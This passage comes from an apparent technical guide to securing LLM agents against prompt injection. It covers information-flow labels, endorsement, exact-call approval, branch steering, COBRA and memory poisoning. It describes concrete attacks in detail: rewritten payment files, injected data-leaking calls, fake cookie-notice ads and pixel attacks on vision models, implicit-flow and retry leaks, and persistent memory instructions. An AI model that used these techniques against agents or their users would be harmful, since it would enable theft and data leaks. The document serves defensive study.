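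A program can also combine endorsement with a list of permitted values, but the order of the steps matters. Suppose it first tests whether an untrusted answer is on the list and endorses the answer only if it is. The test depends on untrusted data, so LLMbda labels everything computed inside the branch as untrusted and the endorsement does nothing. The program has to endorse a copy first and release the copy only if it passes:

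    copy = endorse(trusted, answer)
    if copy is in ["goods", "services", "rent"]
        then copy else answer

An answer that isn't on the list keeps its untrusted label, and later checks will reject it. The list must be fixed in the program, because a list that an attacker could extend would not limit anything.

This method works for categories but not for most amounts and account numbers, which have too many legitimate values to list. For these, Garby and colleagues justify the endorsement by arguing that a user who asks an agent to pay the bill in a particular file has authorised it to trust the bill details in that file. The endorsement records the user's decision to trust the file, but adds no evidence that the bill is genuine.

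Endorsement is therefore defensible when the user has named the source and the kind of value to take from it, and only people the user trusts can change the source. Acme's invoice fails the last condition, since anyone can send an email that claims to come from Acme. The assistant should cap the amount or ask the user before it pays.

The planner is another weak point, because nothing in LLMbda stops it from endorsing more than the task requires. A developer can reduce this risk by checking every plan before it runs and rejecting, for instance, any plan that endorses an account number.

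### When the user tells the agent to obey a document

Garby and colleagues attacked their agent 1,296 times on AgentDojo's banking tasks, using three models. Two attacks succeeded, both on the same task. The user had asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The plan endorsed the payment details, as the legitimate task required, and the agent paid the attacker.

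Labels can't distinguish the genuine file from the rewritten one, because both come from the same place, contain a payee and an amount, and lead to the same tool call. If the plan can't endorse anything from the file, the monitor blocks both the attacker's payment and the user's, and the agent completes fewer tasks. The CaMeL paper reports the same kind of attack in its own tests and places it outside its threat model. The successful attacks on SIEVE, described earlier, also relied on a user who had told the agent to follow a document.

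Garby and colleagues regard this as a limit of information-flow defenses in general, because stopping the attack would require the agent to recognise the new text as suspicious. That may be impossible from the text alone, since a competent thief would write what looks like an ordinary payment request.

Vaguer requests give an attacker still more control. Another AgentDojo task tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL with its policies turned off on this task, an attack succeeded in two runs because the planner had written a small interpreter, which had an instruction for each tool and let the file determine which ones to run. The attacker could therefore choose the calls even though the planner had written the whole program before the file was read.

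Controlling changes to the document would help more than improving the labels. A company could keep payment instructions in a folder that outsiders can't write to. The agent could also store a cryptographic fingerprint of the file when the user reviews it, and withdraw the endorsement if the file later stops matching. If neither is possible, someone should check the payee and the amount just before the payment.

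### Approving a tool or an exact call

The value of that check depends on what the user's approval permits. Dongol compares two versions of an agent that answers email. In each round, the agent reads an email, Alice approves a reply, and the agent sends it. The agent's memory also contains private data that the plan never sends.

In one version, Alice approves the use of the sending tool, and her approval covers the next call to it, whatever the arguments. An attacker emails an instruction to send the private data. The model follows it after Alice approves her reply but before the agent sends that reply, so the monitor allows the call and the attacker receives the data. The injected call also uses up the approval, so the monitor blocks Alice's reply.

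In the other version, Alice approves the exact arguments. An injected call can succeed only if its arguments are identical to those she approved, in which case it does what she wanted. Dongol proved that every approved reply eventually goes out and that nothing else does, as long as injected instructions lead the model to call only the sending tool and the model eventually stops obeying them.

A leak remains. If the private data matches the approved reply, the injected call sends the reply one step early, so an attacker who can measure the timing learns whether the two are equal. This is a much smaller problem than sending the data itself, though it could matter if an attacker can test many guesses.

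For the invoice assistant, the question should therefore be "Pay $4,200 to Acme's registered account?" rather than "Allow the assistant to make payments?". The program has to replace variable names with their values before it asks, because a user can't judge a payment whose amount appears as `#query_llm_0`. The monitor should then accept only a call that matches what the user saw, and accept it only once.

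Some tools for building agents offer user approval as a step in the graph. OpenAI's Agent Builder, as Zenity Labs describes it, has a user-approval node that asks the user before the flow continues. The user can approve an exact call only if its arguments are final by that point. If a model writes them afterwards, the user has approved only the use of a tool.

### Confirmation fatigue

Even exact approval fails if people stop reading the requests. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) warn of confirmation fatigue, where frequent interruptions lead users to approve actions without careful thought. Their agent, Prudentia, is designed to ask for approval less often.

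Prudentia extends FIDES. It tells the planner the conversation's label and each tool's policy, so the planner can avoid calls that would need approval. Before revealing a variable's contents, the planner is supposed to explain why it needs them and which calls it will make next. It can then ask the user to endorse the contents. If an email lists ten jobs that each require a privileged call, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. If no privileged calls will follow, the planner can read the email without asking, which makes its conversation untrusted.

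Kolluri and colleagues count the requests for human input over all the tasks an agent completes. They also measure TCR@k, the share of all tasks it completes with at most k requests. On AgentDojo with the model o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential call made 48.2 requests on average across the whole test suite. An ordinary agent loop that asked only when a label check failed made 32.4, and FIDES made 18.8. Prudentia made about a third as many requests as the agent that always asked. It also completed 59.1% of tasks without asking anything, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for the agent that always asked.

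With o4-mini, Prudentia made 19.2 approval requests and FIDES made 36.8. Prudentia also completed slightly fewer tasks, 73.2% against 75.7%. The request count excludes failed tasks, so an agent can lower it by failing a task that needs many approvals. But the difference in completed tasks is probably too small to explain most of the reduction in requests.

On WASP, a test suite for agents that use a web browser, Prudentia needed no human input and no attack succeeded. Attackers diverted an unprotected agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the website. The users' tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, neither of which requires the agent to read untrusted text. The result is good evidence for hiding such text when the task allows it, but the tasks don't test endorsement.

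None of these experiments measured whether people make good decisions. Kolluri and colleagues counted requests in runs without attacks and assumed that a person would approve them. When assessing security, they assumed that a person would notice and stop any harmful call. People may read 19 requests more carefully than 37, but the study had no human participants, so it could not test this.

Although there are fewer requests, each may also be harder to judge, because endorsing an email requires a person to consider everything a model might find in it, not just check a payee and an amount as they would for a payment. The fake invoices that Sublime Security found in October contained instructions that a human reader couldn't see, so the approval screen should show the exact text that the model will receive. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of such screens to future work, though they suggest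 showing where the data came from and what labels it has.

By design, Prudentia has no equivalent of endorsement for secrets. Whether disclosing private data is acceptable depends on who will receive it and why, so the user has to approve each call that would send it.

Approval is easiest to justify when the user knows something the agent doesn't, such as roughly what Acme usually charges. It offers little protection if the user's only information comes from the email they are supposed to check.

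### Declared outputs in GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub combines several of these ideas in Agentic Workflows, which runs coding agents inside GitHub Actions. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a design in which the agent can read a repository but can't change it directly. The agent submits requests for changes, called safe outputs, and the system holds them until the agent exits. Ordinary code then checks whether the developer allowed that type of change, whether the agent requested too many, and whether the text contains unwanted material such as web addresses or secrets.

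The developer declares the permitted output types in the workflow file. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, the default limits for a run include one new issue and five calls that add labels. The agent supplies the title and body of an issue, and a separate job with permission to write issues creates it. A declared output for labels would have suited the Codex workflow described earlier, which passed a model's answer to a shell command. A stranger could still have caused a wrong label, but the model's answer would not have reached a shell command.

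Some types also fix the destination. When an agent comments on an issue in Linear, a project-management service, the workflow file specifies the issue and the agent writes only the text. The invoice assistant's payment call works the same way. The equivalent output for Jira, a similar service, lets the agent supply the issue's identifier, so an attacker could use an injected instruction to choose where the comment appears.

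Safe outputs limit the kind and number of changes much more tightly than their content. The body of a new issue can have up to 65,000 characters, which is over 400,000 bits even if only 95 different characters are allowed. An attacker could use that space to mislead a maintainer or leave instructions for the next agent that reads the issue. A later workflow should therefore treat the issue as untrusted, even though GitHub's system created it.

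A safe output does not always involve human approval. GitHub warns that some configurations publish text or merge code automatically, and that the need for review depends on the developer's settings. Developers can first try a workflow in staged mode, which produces previews instead of real changes.

The design is still changing. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), dated October 1, is a working draft. In March, GitHub announced plans for policies based on whether a repository is public or private and on the role of the text's author, which would bring the system closer to tracking labels. Automatic merging, which GitHub marks as experimental, needs the most caution. By default, a run can merge only one pull request, but that is enough to put an attacker's code into a project.

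## Constraining branches that untrusted data can choose

Suppose the invoice assistant takes the account from the register and now takes the amount from the company's own purchase order instead of the invoice. The email supplies only the due date, which the assistant uses in a test and never passes to a call. An outsider can still send a forged Acme invoice marked as due today, and the assistant will pay today, perhaps weeks early or before the goods arrive. A forged date far in the future would leave Acme unpaid. A monitor that checks the arguments of `pay` won't catch either forgery.

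Here the email affects which branch the agent takes, which is an implicit flow. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call the attack *branch steering*. The attacker supplies false data that sends the agent down a harmful branch the plan already contains. Fixing the calls in advance doesn't help, because the payment was in the plan from the start.

### Labels that ignore the branch

Dongol gives an example in which labels on data miss such a flow. A plan reads the user's private notes and an outsider's email, asks the quarantined model a question about both, and sends the outsider either 1 or 0 depending on the answer. Both numbers are constants in the program, so they count as public and the monitor allows either message. But an injected instruction can make the quarantined model answer 1 exactly when the notes contain a particular fact, so the outsider learns whether they do. A model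 that ignored the instruction would answer from the email alone, so the agent fails Dongol's test of relative security. It passes the weaker test of explicit secrecy, which covers only the values that calls pass along.

The simplest fix is to ask the question without including the notes, if the task allows it. Otherwise, the monitor must also apply the label of a branch's condition to everything inside the branch. CaMeL does this in its strict mode, and Dongol leaves it to future work.

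### The branch not taken

Labelling the branch that runs is still not enough. CaMeL refuses to send an email from inside a branch that tests a secret bank balance, but Garby and colleagues found that a program can get around this by setting a variable first. They adapted a problem that Fenton described in 1974 and Denning later wrote as ordinary program code. In outline, with `balance` secret and everything else public at the start:

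    tmp = True
    rich = True
    if balance > threshold: tmp = False
    if tmp: rich = False
    if rich: send(outsider, "hello")

| Line | Balance above the threshold | Balance below it |
|---|---|---|
| first `if` | runs, so `tmp` is False and secret | doesn't run, so `tmp` stays True and public |
| second `if` | doesn't run, so `rich` stays True and public | runs, so `rich` is False and public |
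| third `if` | the email goes out | no email |

The outsider gets an email exactly when the balance is above the threshold, yet `rich` is public in both cases. This happens because the monitor raises a variable's label when the program assigns to it inside a secret branch, and in the run shown in the left-hand column the program never makes that assignment.

The same trick works for trust. If the due date from an email replaces the balance, and a payment replaces the message, the email determines whether the payment happens, even though the flag that controls the payment counts as trusted.

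An attacker can't write such a program directly, so CaMeL's planner would have to write it by accident, or take it from text that a user pasted into the request. An accident is plausible because programs often use flags to store the result of an earlier test.

LLMbda avoids the leak with a standard rule called *no high upgrade*. The interpreter stops a program if it tries to change anything still public while inside a branch selected by secret data. The rule applies to the conversation with the model, the only thing an LLMbda program can change in place. In one of Garby and colleagues' examples, the program sends the model a message saying that x is false and then, inside a branch on a secret, sends another saying that x is true. The interpreter blocks the second message.

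Marking the conversation as secret at that moment would protect only the runs in which the branch is taken. In the other runs, the conversation would stay public, and the missing message would reveal the secret. A program can avoid the refusal by raising the conversation's label before the branch, so that the label is the same in every run. The refusal itself can also leak information, which LLMbda's theorem allows.

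### One branch for every tool

Branches can also undo the protection of a fixed plan without any mistake in the labels. When CaMeL's planner turned a request to follow a file's instructions into a small interpreter, as described earlier, the program had roughly this shape:

    for step in quarantined("List the steps", file):
        if step.tool == "pay": pay(step.account, step.amount)
        if step.tool == "schedule": schedule(step.account, step.date)
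        ...and so on for every other tool

The graph stays the same whatever the file contains, but the file determines which tools run, in what order and with what arguments, as the model's output does in an ordinary agent loop. With the eleven tools in Garby and colleagues' banking tests, an attacker who writes a file listing five steps can select any of 11⁵ = 161,051 sequences of calls, before counting the arguments.

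Garby and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's 144 combinations of banking task and attack into two groups. In one group, of 97 combinations, the attack needs a call that no sensible plan for the task would contain, so a fixed plan should be enough to stop it. With its policy checks off, CaMeL resisted the attack in 338 of 340 completed runs in this group, and both failures came from a program of this kind. With the checks on, it resisted the attack in all 313.

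Two failures in 340 is a low rate, but the rate depends on how often users make such requests. The guarantee that an agent will make only planned calls offers little protection when the plan contains every call. A developer can check for this before the plan runs by counting how many privileged calls a single untrusted value can trigger. In the invoice assistant, the due date can trigger two. A plan in which one file can trigger eleven should go back to the user.

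### Agents that operate a screen

Plans for ordinary tools rarely need many branches. Plans for an agent that operates a computer through screenshots, clicks and keystrokes need far more, because the planner can't determine in advance whether a browser is already open, where a button will be, or whether a cookie notice will cover the page.

In January, Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to such agents. The planner writes a complete program before the agent takes any screenshot. At each stage the program has a quarantined vision model describe the screen, asks another quarantined model whether the description fits an expected state, and uses the yes-or-no answer to choose the next branch. The resulting plans are much larger than those for AgentDojo:

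| Average per plan | AgentDojo tasks | Screen tasks, basic prompt | Screen tasks, full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |

In the AgentDojo plans, 79% of branches were ordinary control flow over the plan's own values, whereas the screen plans branch mainly on what the screen seems to show. About half the steps in a screen plan are fallbacks that don't run.

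Screen agents need these fallback branches to make a fixed plan usable, even though an attacker can steer them. On 60 tasks from OSWorld, a test suite of everyday computer work, the agent solved 11 within three attempts with the basic prompt and 35 with the full method.

Even the full method loses much of the ordinary agent's performance. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved as an ordinary agent, the planned version solved 62 within five attempts, which Foerster and colleagues report as retaining up to 57% of performance. It solved 31, or 28%, on the first attempt. The comparison also limited the ordinary agent to 15 steps, and it did much worse than in published results that allowed 50. These were 2025 models, and newer ones should lose less, because Foerster and colleagues found that results depended mostly on how well the planner anticipated what could go wrong.

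#### Steering by advertisement

Foerster and colleagues demonstrated two attacks that need only an advertisement on a page the agent visits. In the first, the ad contains a fake cookie notice. Almost every browsing plan includes a step that finds and dismisses cookie notices, so an attacker can predict that step without seeing the plan. The vision model detects the fake notice, the program clicks on it, and the click takes the agent to a site the attacker chose. In the second, small changes to the ad's pixels cause the vision model to return the wrong place to click, along with a plausible explanation.

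Foerster and colleagues also tried two kinds of cross-checking. The first compared the vision model's answer with the page's underlying structure. It caught the fake notice in simple banner ads, whose structure identified them as advertisements, but missed it in a more flexible format where the attacker could rewrite that information. The second used another model to confirm the vision model's answer. The pixel attack got past this check even when they set it so strictly that it often rejected legitimate actions.

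The harm from these attacks is narrower than from an ordinary prompt injection, because the attacker can't make the agent do anything outside the plan. Steering the agent is also harder when it takes several false answers in a row. The cookie notice attack needs only one, but a plan to transfer money may check the page at many points. Still, the demonstrations give no reason to expect that a better model would make the checks reliable, because any model will have difficulty telling a cookie notice from an ad that looks exactly like one.

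### Constraints for each branch

Foerster and colleagues tested CaMeL without its policies, because a rule about tool calls has nothing to work with when the tool is a click. The same click can open a tab or confirm a bank transfer. Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, presented a way around this in October. Their system, COBRA, checks the network request that a click causes, and applies the same rules to calls made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The rules depend on which branch the agent is in, and COBRA fixes them before the agent reads anything untrusted:

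1. The planner receives the user's request and descriptions of sites and tools that the user has approved. It writes a branching program. If the task needs a critical value that neither the user nor an authorised source can supply, COBRA asks the user for it now.
2. Ordinary code goes through the program and records each branch, its alternatives, the variable it tests and any destinations it names.
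3. In a second call, the planner model states what each branch may do. It lists the permitted sites, operations and tools, and sets limits on particular fields, such as a maximum price.
4. The agent starts work. Whenever the program needs a fact from the screen, the vision model must return a value of a declared type, such as a price or a date, or report that it isn't visible. Ordinary code then tests the value and picks the branch.
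5. COBRA activates that branch's limits, fills in the values found so far, and adds the limits of any branches around it. When the agent leaves the branch, its permissions expire.
6. Two proxies, programs that sit between the agent and the outside world, compare each web request or MCP call with the active limits. If the limits permit a request with a price of $40, a request with $80 in that field doesn't go out. A missing value or one of the wrong type also fails the check.

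For the invoice assistant, the "not due" branch would permit no privileged calls. The "due" branch would permit one payment to Acme's registered account for the amount on the purchase order, and one confirmation to Acme's registered address.

This alone would not stop the forged due date. Zingrillo and colleagues aim to prevent untrusted data from influencing which branch runs, but their mechanism is somewhat weaker because it lets an untrusted value choose a branch if the value satisfies the plan's constraints. The developer could block the forgery by requiring a date that matches the payment terms on the purchase order, or by accepting no date from the invoice. But if the user has told the assistant to go by the invoice, any plausible date passes, and the assistant pays Acme the right amount too early.

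#### Results on STEER-Bench

Zingrillo and colleagues also built STEER-Bench, a set of 101 tasks with 199 attack cases, in settings from bank transfers to changes in a patient's medication. Only 74 of the attack cases can run on agents without COBRA's special features. Those 74 succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent loop and 89.5% against a planner separated from untrusted text. None of the 199 succeeded against COBRA.

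| Agent | Attack cases | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop | 74 | 94.4% |
| Separate planner only | 74 | 89.5% |
| COBRA with the targeted protection off | 199 | 87.6% |
| COBRA | 199 | 0% |

The third row comes from rerunning every attack with one part of COBRA switched off. For example, when permissions no longer expired at the end of a branch, all ten attacks on that weakness succeeded. When COBRA stopped checking whether a value came from an authorised source, 55% of the relevant attacks succeeded. Each part therefore stops some attacks that the others don't, and the attacks can succeed when nothing blocks them.

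A separate planner should, by design, prevent attacks from adding an action outside the plan, yet 89% of the attacks that tried this succeeded in a suite of nine cases. This may be because a single planned action on a screen can cause many different operations.

The zero should be read with some caution. STEER-Bench counts an attack as successful when the targeted action violates the constraints in force at that moment, so it is a better test of whether COBRA enforces its constraints than of whether the planner chose strict enough ones. Zingrillo and colleagues also assume that the attacker can't see the plan or adapt to it. Foerster and colleagues had assumed that the attacker could roughly predict the plan, which seems more realistic for routine tasks.

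COBRA kept 97% of the utility on tasks without attacks, and blocked legitimate actions in four of 138 cases. The 97% is relative to an agent that already has a separate planner, so it excludes the utility lost by separating the planner. COBRA was also compared with the ordinary loop on 361 tasks from another suite, OSWorld-MCP. With Claude Sonnet 5 in both roles, COBRA completed 38.8% within five attempts, and the ordinary loop completed 51.0%. Most of that loss probably comes from planning without seeing the screen. Zingrillo and colleagues reduced it by generating five plans and merging them into a single program with more alternatives. This raised the number of tasks solved on the first attempt from 78 to 105 when GPT-5 planned and a smaller model read the screen. The merged plan also has more branches for attackers to target, so its safety depends even more on the constraints.

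#### Site descriptions and visible traffic

To limit what the agent does at a site, COBRA needs a description of the site's operations, including the form of each request and the fields it carries. Few websites publish one. Without it, COBRA can restrict only which sites the agent contacts. On the WASP browser test suite, COBRA without descriptions blocked five attacks that sent data to another site, but all 14 attacks that misused the same site succeeded. In one, the user asked for a comment on a software project, and the injected text led to a request that would have added an access key to a different project. With descriptions of the two sites, COBRA blocked all 19. The two remaining attacks depended on the meaning of a comment's text, which these rules don't cover.

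Zingrillo and colleagues wrote a crawler that drafts the descriptions. Its drafts contained every operation needed for 18 of 25 web tasks in OSWorld-MCP and 18 of 26 tasks on a copy of Reddit. A person still has to review each draft and approve it again when the site changes. Limits can't be set on fields the description omits, so an incomplete draft can weaken security as well as prevent the agent from finishing a task.

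The second requirement is traffic that a proxy can read. An email program may send messages over a mail protocol that COBRA's proxies don't inspect, and a desktop program can write straight to the disk. In such cases only the fixed plan protects the user. Some important values never appear in the traffic. If an online shop's checkout request contains item numbers but no total, COBRA has to read the total from the screen, where the vision model might pick up a price from an advertisement instead.

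### Forbidding, labelling or limiting

A developer who finds an untrusted value at a branch can remove the branch, let labels block whatever happens inside it, or limit what the branch may do.

Removing the branch is the safest option, and sometimes the assistant loses no functionality. If the purchase order gives the payment terms, the assistant can calculate the due date from those, and the email no longer affects any decision. The developer can also turn the branch into an argument. If the bank accepts scheduled payments, the assistant can always make the same call, with the due date as its third argument. The date may still come from an email, but the monitor can now check it like any other argument and reject a date earlier than the order allows. Neither change would help a screen agent, which has no trusted source for what is on the screen and needs its fallbacks.

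Strict labelling finds every such branch, including those the developer overlooked. In LLMbda, a payment inside a branch that tests an untrusted date fails the check in `pay`, even if the account and the amount are both trusted. Strict labelling also blocks legitimate calls. In Dongol's example, an assistant drafts a reply to an email with access to the user's private notes. The monitor labels every draft as private and blocks them all, including those that don't use the notes. In Garby and colleagues' tests with GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 67% of banking tasks with its policy checks off and 38% with them on. Those checks cover arguments as well as branches, so branches don't account for the whole drop. To let the LLMbda payment go through, a developer has to endorse the date before the branch tests it, which requires the same judgment as any other endorsement.

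Limits let the agent complete more of the tasks, but the attacker may sometimes choose the branch. As with typed answers, the developer should judge the limits by the worst case, the largest loss that the permitted calls could cause in any branch that untrusted data can select.

For the invoice assistant, this is an early payment of the correct amount to the correct supplier, which most companies could tolerate. If a plan changes a patient's dose, the largest permitted dose may be dangerous for that patient, so someone should confirm the value that selects the branch. If the branch is inside a loop, the attacker can choose again on every pass and the losses add up. A limit of $500 per payment offers little protection if a file can trigger a hundred payments, so the plan also needs a limit for the whole run, which the file can't change.

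## Finding the channels the graph leaves out

The limits on the invoice assistant hold only if all data moves along the declared edges. Developers can add a framework's shared channels to the graph, as described earlier, but other connections never appear in it. These may run through retry code, the database behind a tool, or a supplier's description of its tool.

### Seven assumptions to check

Dongol lists seven assumptions that a deployed agent must meet before proofs such as the fence theorem apply to it. They also make a good checklist for a dataflow graph, because breaking any of them can create a connection that the graph doesn't show.

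| Assumption | Requirement | A typical failure | How it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution | Ordinary code runs the plan, and the model can't skip or alter steps | A model carries out the plan itself | The calls in the log differ from the plan |
| Complete mediation | Every tool call and untrusted read passes through the monitor | The agent has a browser with its own network access | Network traffic has no matching entry in the monitor's log |
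| Mediated reads | Untrusted text reaches the model only after the monitor allows the read | The framework adds attachments to the prompt automatically | The prompt contains text from a source the monitor hasn't yet allowed |
| Silent denials | Outsiders can't detect a refused call | An error message, a usage counter or a public log reveals it | An outside test account can tell a refused call from no call |
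| Limited observation | Outsiders can't see the monitor's state or the agent's internal steps | Showing the user a reply loads an image from an outsider's server | A test server receives a request when the agent only displays text |
| Fresh sessions | A new session erases everything the model kept from untrusted text | Long-term memory brings old text back | A marker phrase from one session appears in a later prompt |
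| Trusted channels | Outsiders can't write to trusted sources | A calendar accepts invitations from strangers | A message from an outside test account changes a trusted record |

The last row matters most for the invoice assistant, which relies on outsiders being unable to edit the supplier register. Suppose someone in the accounts department uses another agent to copy suppliers' new bank details from emails into the register. Outsiders can then change the register by sending an email, and an account number copied this way is no more trustworthy than the email it came from.

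Complete mediation also requires the monitor to decide one request at a time. If the user approves a single payment and the agent requests two at once, a monitor that checks both before recording either will let both through.

A plan can leak data or take the wrong action even when every logged call matches it. In one of Dongol's examples, the plan includes a step that sends a variable to the attacker. An injected program makes no calls and only overwrites that variable with a secret before the step runs. The invoice assistant would have the same weakness if its extraction step could run code with access to the plan's variables, because that code could replace the account number after the register lookup. Dongol's remedy combines a sandbox that discards the injected program's writes with a fence that covers reads as well as calls.

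Reads need restricting because they can also send information. Suppose an injected program opens one of two web pages, depending on a secret. Whoever runs the site can see which page the agent requested. The graph should therefore have an edge into, as well as out of, any source whose owner can observe requests.

Refusals can also reveal secrets. In another of Dongol's examples, a user's private setting determines whether the agent may use an internal tool. Outsiders can't see the tool, but if an injected call to it produces a visible error message, they learn the setting. A refusal that displays the call's arguments is worse, since the arguments may contain the secret itself.

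Dongol's proofs that an agent leaks also provide a practical test. The developer runs the agent twice with the same email but different secrets, and compares what an outsider would see. For the invoice assistant, the secret could be another supplier's account number, which should not affect anything that leaves the machine. Comparing the prompts also helps, because a model's answers vary from run to run, but the extraction model's prompt should be identical when only the register changes. A difference proves that an undeclared channel exists. Identical results are weaker evidence, because they cover only the emails and secrets that the developer tried.

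### Retries, error messages and text templates

CaMeL's interpreter tracks labels inside each program the planner writes. When a program fails, an ordinary Python loop outside the interpreter calls the planner again for a new one, without tracking labels. Garby and colleagues point out that each new attempt starts with clean labels, even though it depends on what happened in the previous one.

Even the fact that a program failed can reveal private data. Suppose a program tries to send a message only if a secret bank balance exceeds $500,000. If it does, the policy blocks the message and the program fails. Otherwise, the program skips that line and finishes normally, so the outcome reveals one bit about the balance. Code that reran the program with a new threshold each time could repeatedly halve the range of possible balances, and 20 runs would be enough to find any balance below $1 million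 to the nearest dollar.

Most information-flow systems, including LLMbda, tolerate this kind of leak in a single run. The untracked loop is more serious because it lets the leak repeat without limit. Still, an attacker would need the planner to write such programs, and the planner is unlikely to do so unless untrusted text reaches it.

Error messages can carry untrusted text to the planner. If an attacker's email gives the invoice total as a sentence instead of a number, the conversion fails, the error message includes the sentence, and the planner reads it while writing the next program. CaMeL censors error messages to reduce this risk, but Garby and colleagues note that the censoring has no formal guarantee.

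A developer who needs retries can limit both the number of attempts and what the planner learns from each. If the planner receives one of m fixed reports after each of k attempts, it learns at most k × log₂ m bits. The invoice assistant has seven steps. With four error codes per step and one report for success, m is 29, so three attempts reveal less than 15 bits, far less than a free-text message could carry.

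Labels can also disappear inside the tracked program. Garby and colleagues found that when a program inserted an untrusted value into a text template, CaMeL's interpreter labeled the result trusted, although Denning's rule requires it to stay untrusted. With this bug, a plan that put an account number from an email into a template could get it past the check on `pay`, even if neither the planner nor the attacker meant to evade the check.

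This bug is easy to fix, but a language has dozens of operations and any of them could have a similar one. LLMbda reduces the risk with a general rule that gives the result of a built-in operation the join of every label anywhere inside its arguments. A developer who wants a more precise label has to add a new construct with its own rule. The general rule makes some labels stricter than necessary. For example, when an LLMbda program adds an email with a trusted body and an untrusted recipient to a queue, the body becomes untrusted as well. This does no harm in Garby and colleagues' example, because the program has already checked the body by then.

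### Practising on invented data

The practice phase mentioned earlier lets Garby and colleagues' banking agent retry a failed plan without making the next one untrusted. It works like this:

1. The planner writes a program for the user's request.
2. The agent runs the program on an invented bank account. Tools that would pay or change something do nothing, and the tool that reads files always returns the same placeholder text.
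3. If the program fails, the agent adds the error to the prompt and the planner tries again.
4. Once a program works, or the planner has used up its attempts, it writes a final version in the same conversation. The agent runs this version on the real data.

The error messages in step 3 are safe to read because no outsider supplied the data behind them. The practice data must therefore be invented. If the invoice assistant practised on last month's mailbox, the error messages would bring untrusted text back to the planner.

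An agent that fails halfway through a live run and restarts may pay the same invoice twice. Practising first also prevents this common accident, because the agent doesn't retry its plan on real data.

Because all the practice data is trusted, a plan that breaks a label rule runs without errors in practice and fails only on the real account. Garby and colleagues suggest simulating the labels during practice, so that the planner can correct such plans while its mistakes are still harmless. LLMbda also has no built-in way to recover from errors, so an unexpected file format can end the task.

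The planner also tends to carry details from invented data into the final program. For example, it may copy the description of an invented rent payment, and the program then finds no match in the real account. The agent's prompt warns against this and tells the planner to have the quarantined model find the right record instead.

### Memory that outlasts the session

Many agents keep a long-term memory of user preferences and earlier work, and add relevant entries to the prompt of each new session. If one of those entries came from untrusted text, that text re-enters the prompt long after the session in which the agent first read it.

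In March 2026, Xu, Zhu and colleagues measured how strongly a stored instruction affects an agent (*From Storage to Steering*). They got agents to store an instruction, such as to always use a particular tool, then gave them ordinary tasks. In most tests they cleared the conversation before the tasks, so that only the memory could carry the instruction over. They took 36 tools each from the LangChain and LlamaIndex frameworks and made a safe and a risky version of each. By default, the agent's instructions favored the safe version and the risky one was labelled harmful.

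| What the stored instruction caused | Success rate across three models |
|---|---|
| The agent chose the risky tool | 97.2–100% |
| The agent ran steps in an unsafe order | 52.8–69.4% |
| The effect spread to other kinds of task | 97.2–100% |
| The effect lasted more than 30 rounds | 100% |
| The effect returned after a written correction | 100% |

All these rates were zero when the memory was empty or held only harmless entries. Adding 100 harmless entries to the malicious one barely helped, and the agent still chose the risky tool in 91.7% to 100% of cases.

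Two common precautions gave only partial protection. When a model summarised each conversation before storing it, the instruction remained in the summary in 61% to 64% of trials, and the agent obeyed it in all of them. Xu and colleagues also separated the developer's rules from the user's preferences and told the agent that the rules take priority. The attack's success rate still ranged from 2.8% to 100%, depending on the model and framework. A stated priority, like a message role, influences a model but doesn't guarantee that it will comply.

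These were 2025 models, and the default prompt included a sentence telling them to put stored preferences ahead of ordinary guidelines. Removing that sentence lowered the rate only to 94.4% for two models and left the third at 100%. The attacker planted the instruction through ordinary conversation with the agent, so the results are good evidence of what a stored instruction can do, but not of how easily an email could plant one.

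A fixed graph prevents a stored instruction from changing the choice of tools, as long as nothing that chooses tools reads the memory. Suppose the developer replaces the invoice assistant's fixed graph with a planner, and lets it remember each supplier's usual payment terms. A note from a March email could then influence everything the assistant does in April:

    March email → extraction → note → memory → April planner → every call

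Dongol models a reported attack on ChatGPT in which a web page led the model to store an instruction that leaked the user's messages in later conversations. Starting a new session emptied the conversation and restored the dangerous tools, which stayed available when the agent loaded its memory. Dongol solves this by counting loading the memory as an untrusted read, so a fence withdraws those tools whenever an agent uses its memory. This is safe but will prevent many agents from doing their work.

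Labelling each entry is less drastic, but the labels must be kept when entries are rewritten. Many agents have a model condense their experience into short notes. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this can remove both the suspicious wording and any record of the source, while keeping the part that triggers an action. The paper's rule is that condensing may preserve information but must never give it more authority than its source had. A note's label must therefore be the join of the labels of all its sources. The agent's platform should record the label, because a model that has read the untrusted text can't reliably report where its note came from.

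FIDES assigns a tool call's label to everything the tool may write. However, *MemLineage* (2026) argues that planners such as FIDES lose their labels when a model derives a new memory entry. This is a real danger if a separate background process writes the memory entries, because the agent's label checks don't cover that process. Searching the memory for suspicious passages won't solve this problem. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, notes that harmful influence can survive even when none of the original wording does.

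Deleting a poisoned entry may also not be enough to remove its content from memory. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a test suite for such attacks, distinguishes persistence, where the agent keeps retrieving the original entry, from propagation, where later sessions copy its content into new entries or rewrite harmless ones to include it. If the content has propagated, deleting the original entry leaves the copies in place, so the developer needs to know which entries came from it.

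Some remembered facts need to become trusted, such as payment terms that the user has checked. In *PerMIT* (2026), no operation can change an existing entry's label. Instead, the system shows the user the exact text and, if the user confirms it, saves a trusted copy and leaves the untrusted original unchanged. This form of endorsement leaves a clear record of the decision, but it is only as reliable as the person or program that confirms the text.

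### Databases and files

An ordinary table or file stores a value without its label. If the invoice assistant records each amount it pays and reads those amounts the next month to check a new invoice, nothing marks them as having come from emails.

LLMbda treats unlabelled data as trusted and public by default, so every tool that reads from outside has to attach the right label. The file-reading tool in Garby and colleagues' agent does this, but if a developer forgot the label on another tool, that tool's results would pass every check. Untrusted is a safer default for anything an agent reads back from storage.

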